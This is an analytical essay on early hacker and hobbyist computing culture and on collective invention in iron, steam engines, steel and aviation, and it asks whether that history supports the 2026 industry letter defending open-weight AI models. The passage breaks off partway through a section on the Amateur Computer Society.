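# Hacker and Hobbyist Culture in Early Computing, and Whether Its Pattern Holds for Open AI Models

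## The history in brief and the argument built on it

Hacker culture grew up from the late 1950s among people who explored and improved computers because the work interested them, and who shared what they made. The word "hacker" did not yet mean someone who breaks into other people's systems. Hackers and hobbyists contributed to the personal computer, which from the mid-1970s let individuals own a machine, and to open source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. In a dispute over artificial intelligence, companies and researchers now cite that history to argue that AI models anyone can download will bring innovation in the same way, and that governments should protect those models.

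### From MIT to "open source"

Most later accounts follow the journalist Steven Levy's *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984). It starts in the winter of 1958–59 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with students from the model railway club who wanted to use a computer themselves. The university's IBM 704 cost several million dollars, and professional operators ran it for everyone else. Users handed over a stack of punched cards and waited hours or days for the result. But students could book an hour on the TX-0, a $3 million machine in the same building, and sit at the console themselves, often at two or three in the morning. The TX-0 came with almost no software, so they wrote their own tools and kept them on paper tape in a drawer beside the machine, where the next person could use and improve them.

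In 1975 this kind of work moved off campus. The January cover of *Popular Electronics* showed the Altair 8800, a computer that buyers soldered together from a kit costing about $400. In March, electronics enthusiasts near Stanford University held the first meeting of the Homebrew Computer Club.

In 1983 Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, announced the GNU project to write a free replacement for the Unix operating system. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *When Hackers Were Heroes* (2021) that Stallman had become lonely at the laboratory after his fellow hackers left to build and sell specialised workstations. GNU's licences gave every user the right to adapt the software and hand it on. In 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, wrote Linux, which supplied the core that the free system lacked. In 1998 a group of developers chose the name "open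 source" because they thought it would worry companies less. Levy had ended his book with Stallman as the last of the true hackers, but Haigh points out that within a decade GNU and Linux were challenging the commercial versions of Unix.

### Hackers, hobbyists and tinkerers

The words *hacker*, *hobbyist* and *tinkerer* overlap, and writers often use them interchangeably. A *hacker*, in the older sense, explores and improves computer systems out of interest. A *hobbyist* works on a technology in their own time, without pay. *Tinkerer* is a term from economics. Meyer's *Network of Tinkerers* uses it for people who try to improve a technology for their own reasons, judge the result by their own standards, and see no way of making money from it. A salaried researcher can be a hacker without being a hobbyist, and a hobbyist who hopes to sell a design is not a tinkerer.

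Two of Levy's examples illustrate why the condition about profit matters. In the early 1960s Steve Russell, one of the MIT hackers, wrote *Spacewar*, an early video game, for the PDP-1 computer. Only about fifty PDP-1s ever existed, so Russell had nobody to sell the game to. He left the program in the drawer, and other people in the room improved it. Levy gave this explanation in November 1984 at a conference of some 125 hackers, and Brand (1985) printed the discussion in *How the Information Economy Is Being Created and Shaped*. Levy added that Homebrew members also shared their plans freely at first, but began to keep secrets once there was a lot of money around.

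Levy's best-known contribution is the "hacker ethic", his name for a set of beliefs that he thought the MIT students shared without ever writing them down. It has six tenets:

- Everyone should have "unlimited and total" access to computers, and to whatever else can teach them how the world works. Hackers should always give way to what Levy calls the "Hands-On Imperative".
- "All information should be free."
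- Hackers should "mistrust authority" and work for decentralisation.
- People should judge hackers by their hacking, and not by "bogus criteria" like a degree, a job title, age or race.
- A computer can be a means of making "art and beauty".
- Computers can improve people's lives.

The drawer of tapes illustrates the practical case for the second tenet. If everyone can read the best version of a program, nobody has to write it again, and anyone can improve it. The third tenet follows because an office that decides who may use a machine or see a program hinders this sharing. The MIT students saw IBM as the prime example of such an office.

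Levy told the 1984 conference that nobody at MIT ever swore to these rules, and some hackers rejected parts of them. The programmer Mark Miller said he had always thought intellectual property was a good idea, and he resented the suggestion that hackers as a group opposed it. Bruce Baumgart, who hacked at Stanford's AI laboratory in its early days, remembered bad nights when whoever knew the system best trampled on everyone else's work. The ethic is Levy's summary of an ideal, which he wrote about twenty-five years after the earliest events.

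### Who chose the problem, and who paid

The six tenets don't mention money. The government had paid for the TX-0 and no longer needed it for its military purpose, and the Department of Defense funded the AI laboratory where the hackers later worked. Haigh concludes that MIT was exceptional in having enough computers to leave a couple of surplus ones out for people to play with. Kit computers changed this because hobbyists owned their machines. Bill Burns, a hobbyist from the Homebrew years, told the 1984 conference that with your own computer "there's no us and them". Hobbyists still had to earn a living, though, and Ted Nelson, who wrote the influential book *Computer Lib*, reminded the same meeting that in the Homebrew club's days "people had jobs".

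For every invention in this history, it therefore helps to ask who chose the problem and who paid for the equipment and time. Steve Wozniak designed the first Apple computer to please himself and his friends at the Homebrew club, while Hewlett-Packard paid his salary as a calculator engineer. Ken Thompson began Unix in 1969 because he wanted a system he would enjoy working in. He used a little-used machine owned by his employer, Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T.

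Thompson and Wozniak each chose his own problem, and a large company paid for much of what he needed, though in different proportions. Bell Labs gave Thompson his time and his computer, while Wozniak lived on his Hewlett-Packard salary. A history that treats both men as amateurs therefore overstates the role of unpaid enthusiasts, and one that treats both as employees overstates the role of corporate research. Anyone arguing about what governments or companies should do today needs to know which of these arrangements produced the results.

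### What an open model is

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called *weights*. According to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026), Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open-weight model yet when they came out in July 2026. At one byte each, the weights would fill 2.8 terabytes.

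In *pre-training*, the first and most expensive stage of training, the developer's computers process a very large body of data and automatically adjust the model's weights, repeatedly, until it predicts that data well. *Fine-tuning* adapts the model to a particular purpose by training it further on much less data, at a fraction of the cost. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals so that it writes lyrics in his style.

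An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes anything else. A *fully open model*, such as the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models, also comes with its training code and data. Most of what people call "open source AI" is only open-weight.

A programmer who has a model's weights can run the model on their own hardware, study it and fine-tune it. Someone who also has the code and data, and enough computing power, can train it again from the start and change its design. Nobel and colleagues compare the weights to a baked cake, from which nobody can work out the exact recipe. They argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used the weights of its Llama 2 model to build the next generation, Llama 3. That is a fair account of what weights alone permit, but the code and data would have helped only an engineer who could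 also pay for another round of pre-training.

With an open-weight model, outsiders choose what to adapt the model for, and the company that pre-trained it has already paid most of the cost. That looks more like the TX-0, which the government bought and students used, than like the Altair.

### The letter of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, and released the downloadable weights on 27 July. The company said K3 rivalled the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading American developers. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that investors were alarmed and that policymakers in Washington discussed a crackdown on Chinese AI.

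According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List in 2025. This trade blacklist would in effect have barred Americans from access to them without a licence. The White House had considered an executive order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation blocked these plans, but some of those officials had since left the government.

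By 24 July the administration had taken a narrower public position. Officials backed open-weight models in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model Fable by covert *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said such copying could bring sanctions and Entity List designations, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Officials had also privately considered banning American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the *New York Times*. The administration dropped the idea for the time being after the technology industry protested.

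Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is the best-known of those protests and the fullest statement of the argument from history. Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition behind it. The signatories mention neither China nor Moonshot. They begin with the 1980s, when "early open-source software pioneers" challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. The pioneers wanted developers everywhere to be able to study, modify and improve software. Open-source software now supports most of the internet and runs inside the world's largest technology companies and the US military. The signatories write that the United States "now faces a similar choice with artificial intelligence".

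From there they make four claims about open weights:

- Startups, businesses, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task.
- Rivalry among developers, cloud providers and chipmakers brings costs down and spreads the gains.
- Customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on a single supplier.
- Openness may make AI safer, since more people can examine a model and repair its faults, "just as open-source software demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

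They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation as part of a tradition of building on existing technology, but accept that unlawful extraction from closed models calls for targeted legal remedies.

The letter's history covers only software and leaves out the Altair and the Homebrew Computer Club. The people it calls open source pioneers could not have used that name before 1998, when the term was coined. Stallman's aim was users' freedom rather than national leadership, and Torvalds began Linux in Finland. The comparison may still hold, but the signatories have shaped the history to support an argument about American competitiveness.

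Benzinga's *Meta, Microsoft, Palantir, Nvidia and 21 Others Sign Letter* (2026) counted twenty-five companies and organisations as signatories when the letter appeared. Microsoft announced that more than 270 had signed by 3 August 2026, and later stopped adding names. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply three days after the letter (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

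Commercial interest explains a good deal of this. Nvidia, for instance, gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to models that only they hold, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The signatories include a few community groups, such as AI Tinkerers and EleutherAI, but most of the rest are companies.

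### An op-ed, and an earlier version

Hobbyists have a larger place in an op-ed that appeared five weeks before the letter. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on the Olmo models, wrote it with Kevin Xu, who runs the newsletter *Interconnected*. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, begin with the free software movement at MIT in 1983, in a period when, as they tell it, even improving a printer meant dealing with a large corporation such as Xerox. They credit open source with three benefits:

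- It opened technical education to every student.
- It let people try out ideas "in a dorm room, garage, or basement" for nothing; some of these stayed hobbies, and others, such as the first version of Facebook, became large companies.
- It gave small firms a way to compete with large ones, with Linux as the answer to the Windows monopoly.

Then they ask: "Does AI change any of this? No."

The whole comparison rests on that one-word answer, and the reasons they give for it concern the market more than the technology. They argue that Anthropic and OpenAI are concentrating power, and that open-weight models are the only counterweight available to startups, schools and businesses. On safety, they grant that open models near the frontier of capability deserve monitoring, but hold that transparency mostly makes open models more secure, because more engineers can correct unwanted behaviour. They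 do not discuss whether a person in a dorm room can do to a model what an earlier student could do to a program.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had made the same comparison in 2024, when he predicted that open models would overtake closed ones as Linux had overtaken closed versions of Unix. Nobel and colleagues wrote partly in reply to him. They accepted that some benefits of open source would probably carry over, but argued that others would not, because outsiders get less access to an open-weight model than to an open source program and because a handful of companies control development.

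### The argument, premise by premise

None of these writers sets out the argument step by step. It depends on five premises, some of which they state and some of which they assume.

1. Tinkerers who share their work often come before a new industry. The letter and the op-ed pass over this and go straight from one precedent to AI. Meyer supplies the general claim. Hobbyists and experimenters invented the aeroplane, he notes, and some personal computers. People who see no profit in a technology would rather share their work than labour alone, and when one of them does see a product in it, that person may leave to found a company, so that an industry can arise. An earlier paper, Meyer's *Episodes of Collective Invention*, sets the personal computers of 1975–1985 beside American mass-production steel of 1866–1885. The weak word is "often": a few successes cannot tell us how many such networks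 came to nothing.

2. Tinkerers helped cause the personal computer and open software. Brand, who edited the 1984 transcript, put this at its strongest: no other group he knew of had "set out to liberate a technology and succeeded", and the hackers had done it against the indifference of corporate America. Haigh is more reserved. He points to the hundreds of thousands of computers that Apple, Radio Shack and Commodore had sold by the end of the 1970s, a commercial success that sits badly with a story about an anticommercial ethic. The dispute is over causation, and in particular whether personal computers would have arrived at about the same time without the hobbyists.

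3. Open models give outsiders something they can afford to change. The signatories emphasise that nobody has to train a model from scratch. For $400 a hobbyist in 1975 got the whole machine, and could alter any part of it. The weights of an open model cost nothing, but running 2.8 trillion of them is beyond any home computer, so the truth of this premise depends on which model the outsider picks and what they want to do to it.

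4. The changes accumulate. In an open source project a programmer sends a correction back, the maintainers accept it, and the next release contains it for everyone. Someone who fine-tunes a model alters their own copy. The signatories write that a broad community can improve open models "over time", which requires some route from that copy to the next model.

5. Openness does no more harm than it did then. The signatories concede that nobody can recall weights after release, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They reply that outsiders can breach and misuse closed models too, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. What the premise calls for, however, is a comparison with the harm that open software did.

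The holders conclude that open model development will produce major innovation and that governments should protect it. The first claim is a prediction and the second a recommendation, so they need different support. The first four premises bear on the prediction, while the recommendation also needs the fifth. The recommendation has further support that doesn't depend on the history, since what the signatories write about prices, competition and dependence on one supplier could be true even if no hobbyist ever invented anything with an open model.

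"Innovation" is ambiguous too. It can mean a hospital cheaply adapting a model to its own paperwork, or an outsider finding a technique that the large laboratories missed. The signatories write mostly about hospitals, factories and startups, whereas the Homebrew club and Linux are evidence about outsiders who invent.

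## Why tinkerers share their work before an industry exists

The argument for open models starts from the claim that tinkerers who share their work often come before a new industry. Make's *Kits and Revolutions* (2012), a popular version of this claim, credits amateurs with much of early aviation and traces Detroit's car factories to people who built steam and petrol engines at home. One of its examples is Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian aviator who offered readers of *Popular Mechanics* free aeroplane plans in June 1910. But *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (Meyer, 2025) dates a wave of new aircraft firms to 1908, so his plans came after the industry had begun.

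Economic historians have found many earlier examples of sharing, but in most of them, those who shared were firms or professional engineers who were improving an industry that already existed.

### Ironmasters in Cleveland

The economic historian Robert Allen introduced the term *collective invention* in 1983. It describes rival firms telling each other how they have built their equipment and how well it works, with each firm then improving a little on their shared design. His example was the iron industry of Cleveland, a district in north-east England, from 1850 to about 1875.

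A blast furnace makes iron by burning fuel with ore in a tall stack while engines blow in hot air. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, recounts Allen's finding that taller furnaces and hotter air saved fuel. Ironmaking firms spent little on research. When one of them built a new furnace, it disclosed its design and results at engineering societies, in journals and to visitors from competing works. Nobody patented the changes, so the next firm could build a slightly taller or hotter one. Furnace height and air temperature rose steadily in small steps.

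Nuvolari and Francesco Rullani, in a chapter of St.Amant and Still's *Handbook of Research on Open Source Software* (2007), set out three conditions that Allen thought made this sharing possible. Nobody had a theory of how blast furnaces worked, so engineers could only extrapolate from existing ones, and they could do this better with more results. Firms hired independent consultants to design one furnace at a time, and publishing a success helped a consultant find the next job. Many ironmasters also owned iron mines, and their ore became more valuable when the average furnace in the district improved.

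The last condition explains why an owner would help a competitor. Some of the competitor's gain came back to the owner through the price of ore. These men were in business and expected to profit, so they do not fit Meyer's definition of a tinkerer.

### Cornwall before and after 1811

Cornwall's copper and tin mines needed steam engines to pump out water, and the coal to run them had to be shipped from Wales. James Watt's engine used far less coal than the older Newcomen engine, but Watt had patented its central feature, the separate condenser, in 1769, and Parliament extended the patent to 1800. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall and charged each mine a third of the money it saved on fuel. They refused to license their invention to Cornish engineers who wanted to improve on it. Jonathan Hornblower, for example, had built a new type of engine in 1781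 but could not develop it further.

When the patent expired, the mines stopped ordering from Boulton and Watt. According to Nuvolari, the owners were content to save the fees and neglected their engines over the next decade. Then in 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report on every engine's design, operation and performance. It was called *Lean's Engine Reporter* after its first compiler, Joel Lean. The measure of performance was "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot on a bushel of coal.

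Watt's engines had reached a duty of about 26 million. William Pole, in his 1844 treatise on the Cornish engine, put the average duty at 28 million in 1821 and at more than 50 million when he wrote, while the best engines had gone from 47 million to over 100 million. Pole found it hard to say who had made which improvement because there were so many small ones.

People in Cornwall shared for much the same reasons as those in Cleveland. Engineers worked for several mines for a fee, and a good figure in the *Reporter* advertised their work. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they cared about how well engines performed on average. Resentment of Watt also played a part. Richard Trevithick, who built the first high-pressure engine of the Cornish type in 1812, let anyone copy it. Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* (2019), calculate that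 Cornwall's share of British steam engine patents fell from about 9 per cent before 1813 to under 1 per cent in the following forty years. The mines even avoided a patented engine by James Sims, although it had the second-best duty in the *Reporter*.

Cornwall comes closer than any other episode to showing that sharing speeds up invention. The patent ended eleven years before the reports began, and engines did not improve much in between, which suggests that freedom to copy was not enough without a way to compare results. But Trevithick's high-pressure design arrived within about a year of the first report, and expanding copper mining gave engineers many new engines to experiment on. The reports probably explain part of the later improvement, but nobody can say how much.

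Nobody in Cornwall ended the sharing, and the *Reporter* kept appearing until 1904, long after the best years. Copper mining there shrank from the 1850s as cheaper deposits opened overseas, and average duty slowly declined with it. Cornwall's share of the world's copper production fell from about two-thirds in the 1820s to 3 per cent in the 1870s.

### Why the steel mills stopped

American mass-production steel is one of the two cases in Meyer's *Episodes of Collective Invention*. It was made with the Bessemer process, which turns molten iron into steel by blowing air through it. Different people held American patents that blocked each other, and in 1866 they formed a patent pool to license them together. According to Bessen and Nuvolari, a firm that paid $5,000 and a royalty of about $5 a ton received plans for a mill and could send two people to train at the pool's plant in Troy, New York.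 In return, it also had to open its own mill to the pool's members. Building a mill cost $80,000 to $200,000, so the entry fee was small by comparison.

The five or six leading engineers met often. One of them, John Fritz, recalled that "we met as a band of loving brothers". Alexander Holley, who drew up the plans for six of the mills, also wrote between fifteen and twenty technical reports for licensees. Between 1867 and 1877 the price of a ton of steel rail, less the cost of the pig iron that went into it, fell from $122 to $27.

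In 1877 the existing mills formed a new pool of the patents still in force, ten of which were Holley's, and stopped looking for new members. Bessen and Nuvolari treat that year as the end of extensive sharing, whereas Meyer dates the end of the episode to 1885.

Bessen and Nuvolari explain the timing by prices. They point out that sharing a method doesn't reduce an inventor's profit while an older, costlier technology still supplies much of the market, although economists normally expect competitors to use a shared method to undercut the inventor. Suppose, for example, that the old process costs $10 a unit to run and the new one $6, and that the capital for each unit of output costs another $1. Too few firms can run the new process to supply everybody, so old producers stay in business and the price stays at $10. A firm with the new process then earns $10 − $6 − $1 = $3 a unit above the normal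 return on its capital. If it finds a way to cut its running cost to $5, it earns $4 a unit, whether or not it tells a neighbour, because the neighbour's cost doesn't affect the price. The neighbour may also share improvements in return.

Once the new process has replaced the old one and anyone can enter, competition pushes the price down to $6 + $1 = $7, and the extra profit disappears. A firm that discovers the $5 method now earns $1 a unit if it keeps the secret and nothing if it shares it, so secrecy and patents become worth having at about this point.

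Lack of knowledge limited the use of the new process in American steel. Holley was one of perhaps three or four people in the country who could build and run a Bessemer plant. American Bessemer steel made up less than 1 per cent of all rail sold in 1867 and 57 per cent in 1877, the year the mills closed their club. American power weaving followed the same pattern. The Boston Manufacturing Company patented its loom and charged other mills $15 for a licence, but a loom it ran itself earned more than $200 a year. It stopped licensing to outsiders and used its machine shop for its own mills. By 1833 power looms had replaced hand weaving in their market, and the number of loom patents then rose sharply.

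Bessen and Nuvolari acknowledge that a firm in the early phase might do even better by selling a licence. Sharing is the better choice when licences are expensive to negotiate, especially if both sides expect to make a long series of improvements. Their model suits Cornwall less well, since a district that produced two-thirds of the world's copper must have had some influence on its price. They also chose three episodes in which people shared, and did not look for industries where old and new technologies existed side by side but nobody shared.

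### Free revealing, and when it pays

*Profiting from voluntary information spillovers* (Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel, 2003) uses a stricter term, *free revealing*, for an inventor who voluntarily gives up all rights to information and lets every interested party have it without paying. The *Engine Reporter* meets that definition, but the steel pool does not, because the mills shared only with those who had paid to join.

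One reason that people or firms who invent something for their own use might share it with rivals is that the alternatives are often poor. Outside drugs and chemicals, licences usually bring in very little. Secrecy doesn't last long either. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied 100 American firms and found that the details of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year. Many inventors who don't share their work can therefore expect others to learn about it anyway.

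The inventor may also gain from sharing. IBM was the first to make computer chips with copper wiring instead of aluminium. It kept the process secret at first, but later released more and more detail because it needed special machinery that suppliers would design only if they could sell it to the whole industry. Technicon, which made automatic blood analysers, adopted more than twenty improvements from hospital laboratories without paying for them. The laboratory scientists got better machines and credit for being first.

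Harhoff and colleagues turn this into a model with two firms that use a technology and a manufacturer that might improve it. Four quantities decide the outcome:

- α, the strength of competition: how much the inventor loses for each dollar its rival gains.
- γ, the generality of the invention: how much of its value the rival can get out of it.
- μ, the improvement: how much value the manufacturer adds.
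- c, the cost to each user of adopting the manufacturer's version.

Suppose an invention is worth $100 to the firm that made it if the firm keeps it secret. A manufacturer could double its value to $200, so μ is 1, and adopting the improved version would cost the firm $25. A rival with different equipment would get only 60 per cent of the benefit, or $120, and every dollar the rival gains costs the inventor 50 cents. If the inventor reveals the invention, it gets $200 − $60 − $25 = $115, which is more than the $100 from secrecy. If the two firms compete so closely that every dollar the rival gains costs the inventor a full dollar, revealing yields only $200 − $120 − $25 = $55, so the inventor keeps the secret.

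In general, when δ is the value of the secret invention, revealing pays if

γ < (μ − c/δ) / (α(1 + μ)).

With the first set of figures, the right-hand side is 0.75, and 0.6 is below it. The manufacturer will make the improved version only if the rival also wants it, which requires γμ > c/δ. An inventor therefore does best to reveal something that others can use, but not quite as well as the inventor can.

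In this model, competition is the main reason sharing can hurt an inventor. People who have nothing to sell face no competition (α is zero), so they lose nothing when others gain, and sharing benefits them as long as the improvement is worth more than it costs to adopt.

### The aeroplane

The people who tried to build flying machines before 1903 fit that description better than any ironmaster. *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (Meyer, 2013) describes decades of experiments in many countries. Experimenters shared results through journals, clubs, letters and visits, and they copied and changed each other's designs. They also took out hundreds of patents, but treated these as a form of publication. When the German Otto Lilienthal patented his glider in 1893, the patent office classified it under "Sport". Santos-Dumont and the Australian Lawrence Hargrave thought it better not to patent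 at all, at least until somebody had made the technology work.

Meyer, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, has since assembled about 14,000 aeronautical patents and related publications. In his 2025 paper, he reports that the experimenters rarely wrote of starting a business. They worked on several approaches at once, including steerable balloons, fixed-wing gliders and machines with flapping wings, and nobody knew which would succeed. Many thought that publishing would give them a part in a great invention and that other enthusiasts would appreciate it.

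About 40 per cent of the contributors whose occupation is known were engineers, and that share rose over the period. These engineers generally didn't build flying machines for a living, but they brought professional training to the work.

According to *The role of patents in the history of aviation*, published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the Wright brothers withdrew from this community of experimenters once they realised that their machine could work and had commercial potential. They applied for a patent on the machine's control system in 1903, the year of their first powered flight, and received it in 1906. Octave Chanute, the engineer who had passed European results on to Americans and whose design the brothers had drawn on, criticised them for learning from the community and then refusing to share with it.

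Public flights from around 1906 convinced many other people that flight was possible. Aeronautical patents had been growing by 5 to 7 per cent a year, about as fast as patents in general, and then rose sharply. But few of the new firms collected patents at first. Companies' share of aeronautical patents reached a quarter only during the First World War, when armed forces were buying aircraft in quantity.

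The journal article *Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation* (2012) argues that secrecy and a patent war among American pioneers caused the United States to fall behind Europe in aviation before 1914. This comparison of two continents in one period is weak evidence that openness causes progress, because they differed in much besides their attitude to patents.

### Meyer's model of a network of tinkerers

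Meyer's *Network of Tinkerers* models this history. Meyer assumes that tinkerers see no profit in the technology they want to improve, then derives why they share their work, why they specialise and standardise, and why one of them may eventually leave. The formula and arithmetic below are only illustrations of those steps, and the numbers are invented.

**Sharing.** Two people build gliders. Each makes 5 units of progress a year alone, where a unit is whatever the builder counts as an improvement. Drawing plans and writing letters for the other costs 1 unit of work, which leaves 4. Their gliders differ, so each can use only 60 per cent of what the other finds out, or 2.4 units. Each ends the year with 6.4 units instead of 5. Neither has to subtract anything for having helped the other, because neither sells gliders. In a network of *n* people who each make *q* units of progress and can use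 a fraction *f* of everyone else's, each member gets

q + (n − 1) × f × q.

The result depends on *f*. If the two gliders were so different that each builder could use only a fifth of the other's findings, each builder would get 4.8 units and would do better working alone.

Sharing lets tinkerers specialise. A glider needs both wings and controls, so a lone builder has to divide the year between them. In a network, one person can work on wings all year while another works on controls. Suppose this raises each person's progress from 4 units to 6. Each then gets 6 units from their own work and 3.6 from the other's, or 9.6 in total. A member may even do best by working on the network itself. Someone who gave up 6 units of their own progress to edit a newsletter, and so attracted two more builders, would gain 7.2 units from the newcomers. Lean's reports and Chanute's correspondence were work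 of this kind.

Members can use more of each other's results if they standardise their terms, measurements and basic designs. For example, if this work reduces each member's own output from 6 units a year to 5 but raises the usable share of others' results from 60 to 80 per cent, each member of a group of two gets 9 units instead of 9.6. With these figures, groups of four or more gain from standardising.

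| Arrangement | Own progress | Gain from each other member | Total per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 5 | – | 5 |
| Two people share | 4 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Two people share and specialise | 6 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Five people share and specialise | 6 | 3.6 | 20.4 |
| Five people also adopt a standard | 5 | 4 | 21 |

The history of flight fits this at least in part. As the field grew, its vocabulary became standard across languages, but no single design dominated until after the Wrights.

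A tinkerer leaves the network when founding a firm looks worth more than what the other members share. In the five-person network with a standard, each member gets 21 units a year, 16 of them from the others. Suppose that a saleable aircraft would be worth 100 units a year to its inventor, and that anyone who founds a firm loses access to the network. While the chance of success looks like 5 per cent, the firm is worth 5 units a year on average, and the tinkerer stays. If a public flight raises that chance to 30 per cent, the firm is worth 30, and the tinkerer leaves to do focused research in private. Each remaining member then loses 4 units a year. After enough departures the network has little left to offer, and *Episodes of Collective Invention* describes such episodes ending this way.

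The model's assumptions don't fully explain why tinkerers share. In the two-person example, a builder who read the other's letters but never replied would keep all 5 units of their own progress and gain 2.4, for a total of 7.4, compared with 6.4 from sharing. Meyer's tinkerers make an agreement, so they could exclude such a person, but anyone can buy a journal. Those who publish must have some other reward, most likely the credit that Meyer's aeronautical writers hoped for. This makes the model somewhat fragile, because credit depends on people caring who was first.

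The model also explains little about how an industry grows after the first departure. Meyer himself wrote in 2025 that economists have done little to model the change from an open phase to an industrial one. In *Open source projects as horizontal innovation networks*, von Hippel (2002) suggests that this change depends partly on the cost of copying. Users can do without manufacturers altogether if some have reason to invent, some have reason to share, and they can copy and distribute the result as cheaply as a company could. Where copying is expensive, as with aircraft, users invent and firms take over production. Software costs almost nothing to copy, which helps explain why open source has continued past the point at which other episodes ended.

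### Does tinkering usually come first?

The episodes show that sharing before an industry exists is possible and can be rational, but not that it is usual. Allen, Nuvolari and Meyer all studied technologies that succeeded, because those leave reports and patents and give historians a reason to write about them. Communities that shared their results and got nowhere are much less likely to have been studied.

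Of these episodes, only the aeroplane and the personal computer clearly had hobbyists working before an industry existed. Cleveland already had an iron industry, and Cornwall already had a copper mining industry. American Bessemer steel was a new business, but its founders were investors who had bought patent rights.

Some major inventions did not go through a phase of shared tinkering. Radio amateurs had used crystal detectors for decades, but salaried physicists at Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor devised the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959. The kit computers of the 1970s used such chips, so the hobbyists who preceded the personal computer industry relied on an existing semiconductor industry. Schrape's (2024) review of this literature, *Distributed Innovation Processes*, concludes that shared invention and in-house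 research usually complement each other.

von Hippel brings together studies that counted who first developed the important innovations in a number of fields. The answers differ enormously:

| Field | Innovations counted | Developed by users |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific instruments, first of their type | 4 | 100% |
| Scientific instruments, major improvements | 44 | 82% |
| Snowboards, skateboards and windsurfers, first of their type | 3 | 100% |
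| The same sports, major improvements | 45 | 58% |
| Computers that set a performance record, 1944–1962 | 143 | 25% |
| Engineering polymers | 6 | 0% |
| Additives for plastics | 16 | 0% |

The users counted here include companies and laboratories as well as people at home, so the figures overstate what hobbyists did. Only the sports equipment looks much like tinkering. In Hawaii in the 1970s, a group of windsurfers who kept falling off in mid-jump added foot straps to their boards, and within days their friends had made their own. By 1998 more than a million people windsurfed. That is a success for users, but the windsurfing board industry is tiny compared with steel or aviation.

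Other hobbies have led to no industry. Experimenters with flapping wings belonged to the same societies as glider builders and published as openly, but no aircraft industry came from their work. Model railways, the hobby that first brought together the MIT students Levy describes, came after the railway industry.

Even where tinkerers came first, they may not have caused the industry that followed. Lighter engines made powered flight feasible for anyone trying, and could have led to both the experimenters and, a little later, the industry. Von Hippel's account of *lead users* raises the same difficulty. Lead users need something months or years before most of the market does, and build it themselves because nobody sells it yet. They come first by definition, and a manufacturer might have met the need anyway once enough customers felt it. In that case, tinkerers at most brought the product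 to market sooner, unless they also found a design the manufacturer would have missed.

A fair test would need two counts. The first would cover every large industry founded in a given period and record how many had a phase in which unpaid people shared designs. The second would cover every community of tinkerers that had a society or a journal in, say, 1880 or 1970, before anyone knew the outcome, and record how many led to an industry within thirty years. The two counts can give very different answers. If eight out of ten new industries had a hobby phase, tinkering would look almost essential. But if there had been 200 such communities in the same period, and each of the eight industries came from a different one, only 4 per cent of the communities would have led to an industry.

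The studies in von Hippel's table give a version of the first count, but only within single fields and only for innovations that mattered commercially. Meyer's aviation database includes failures, such as flapping wings, but only within a field that succeeded. Neither source gives the second count, which is the one that matters for a prediction about people now working with open models. To estimate the effect of sharing itself, a historian would also have to compare fields that were alike except that people shared their designs in some and kept them secret in others, and measure how much sooner the fields that shared got a working product.

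A low success rate would weaken the prediction more than the case for leaving tinkerers alone. Most aeronautical experimenters failed but did little harm to anyone else, and one working aeroplane was valuable enough to make up for many failed designs.

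## Whether hobbyists caused the personal computer

The personal computer fits Meyer's pattern at least in the order of events, since hobbyists came first and an industry followed. It is harder to say whether hobbyists caused the personal computer, because chipmakers, corporate laboratories and government programmes were also moving towards small computers at the time, and many early hobbyists worked for one of them.

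### Amateurs without the parts

In 1966 Stephen Gray, an editor at the trade magazine *Electronics*, founded the Amateur Computer Society. It was little more than a newsletter that he typed and copied himself. According to *From ACS to Altair* (2025), part of an online history of the personal computer, the society had about seventy members by the spring of 1967. Those whose jobs are known worked for large computer, electronics or aerospace firms, national laboratories or universities.

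Gray reported in January 1968 that members who answered a survey had spent an average of two years and $650 on their projects, and that only two had a complete machine. Jim Sutherland had taken home a retired power-plant control computer from his job at Westinghouse and rebuilt it. Hans Ellenberger, in Switzerland, had built what was really a desktop calculator.

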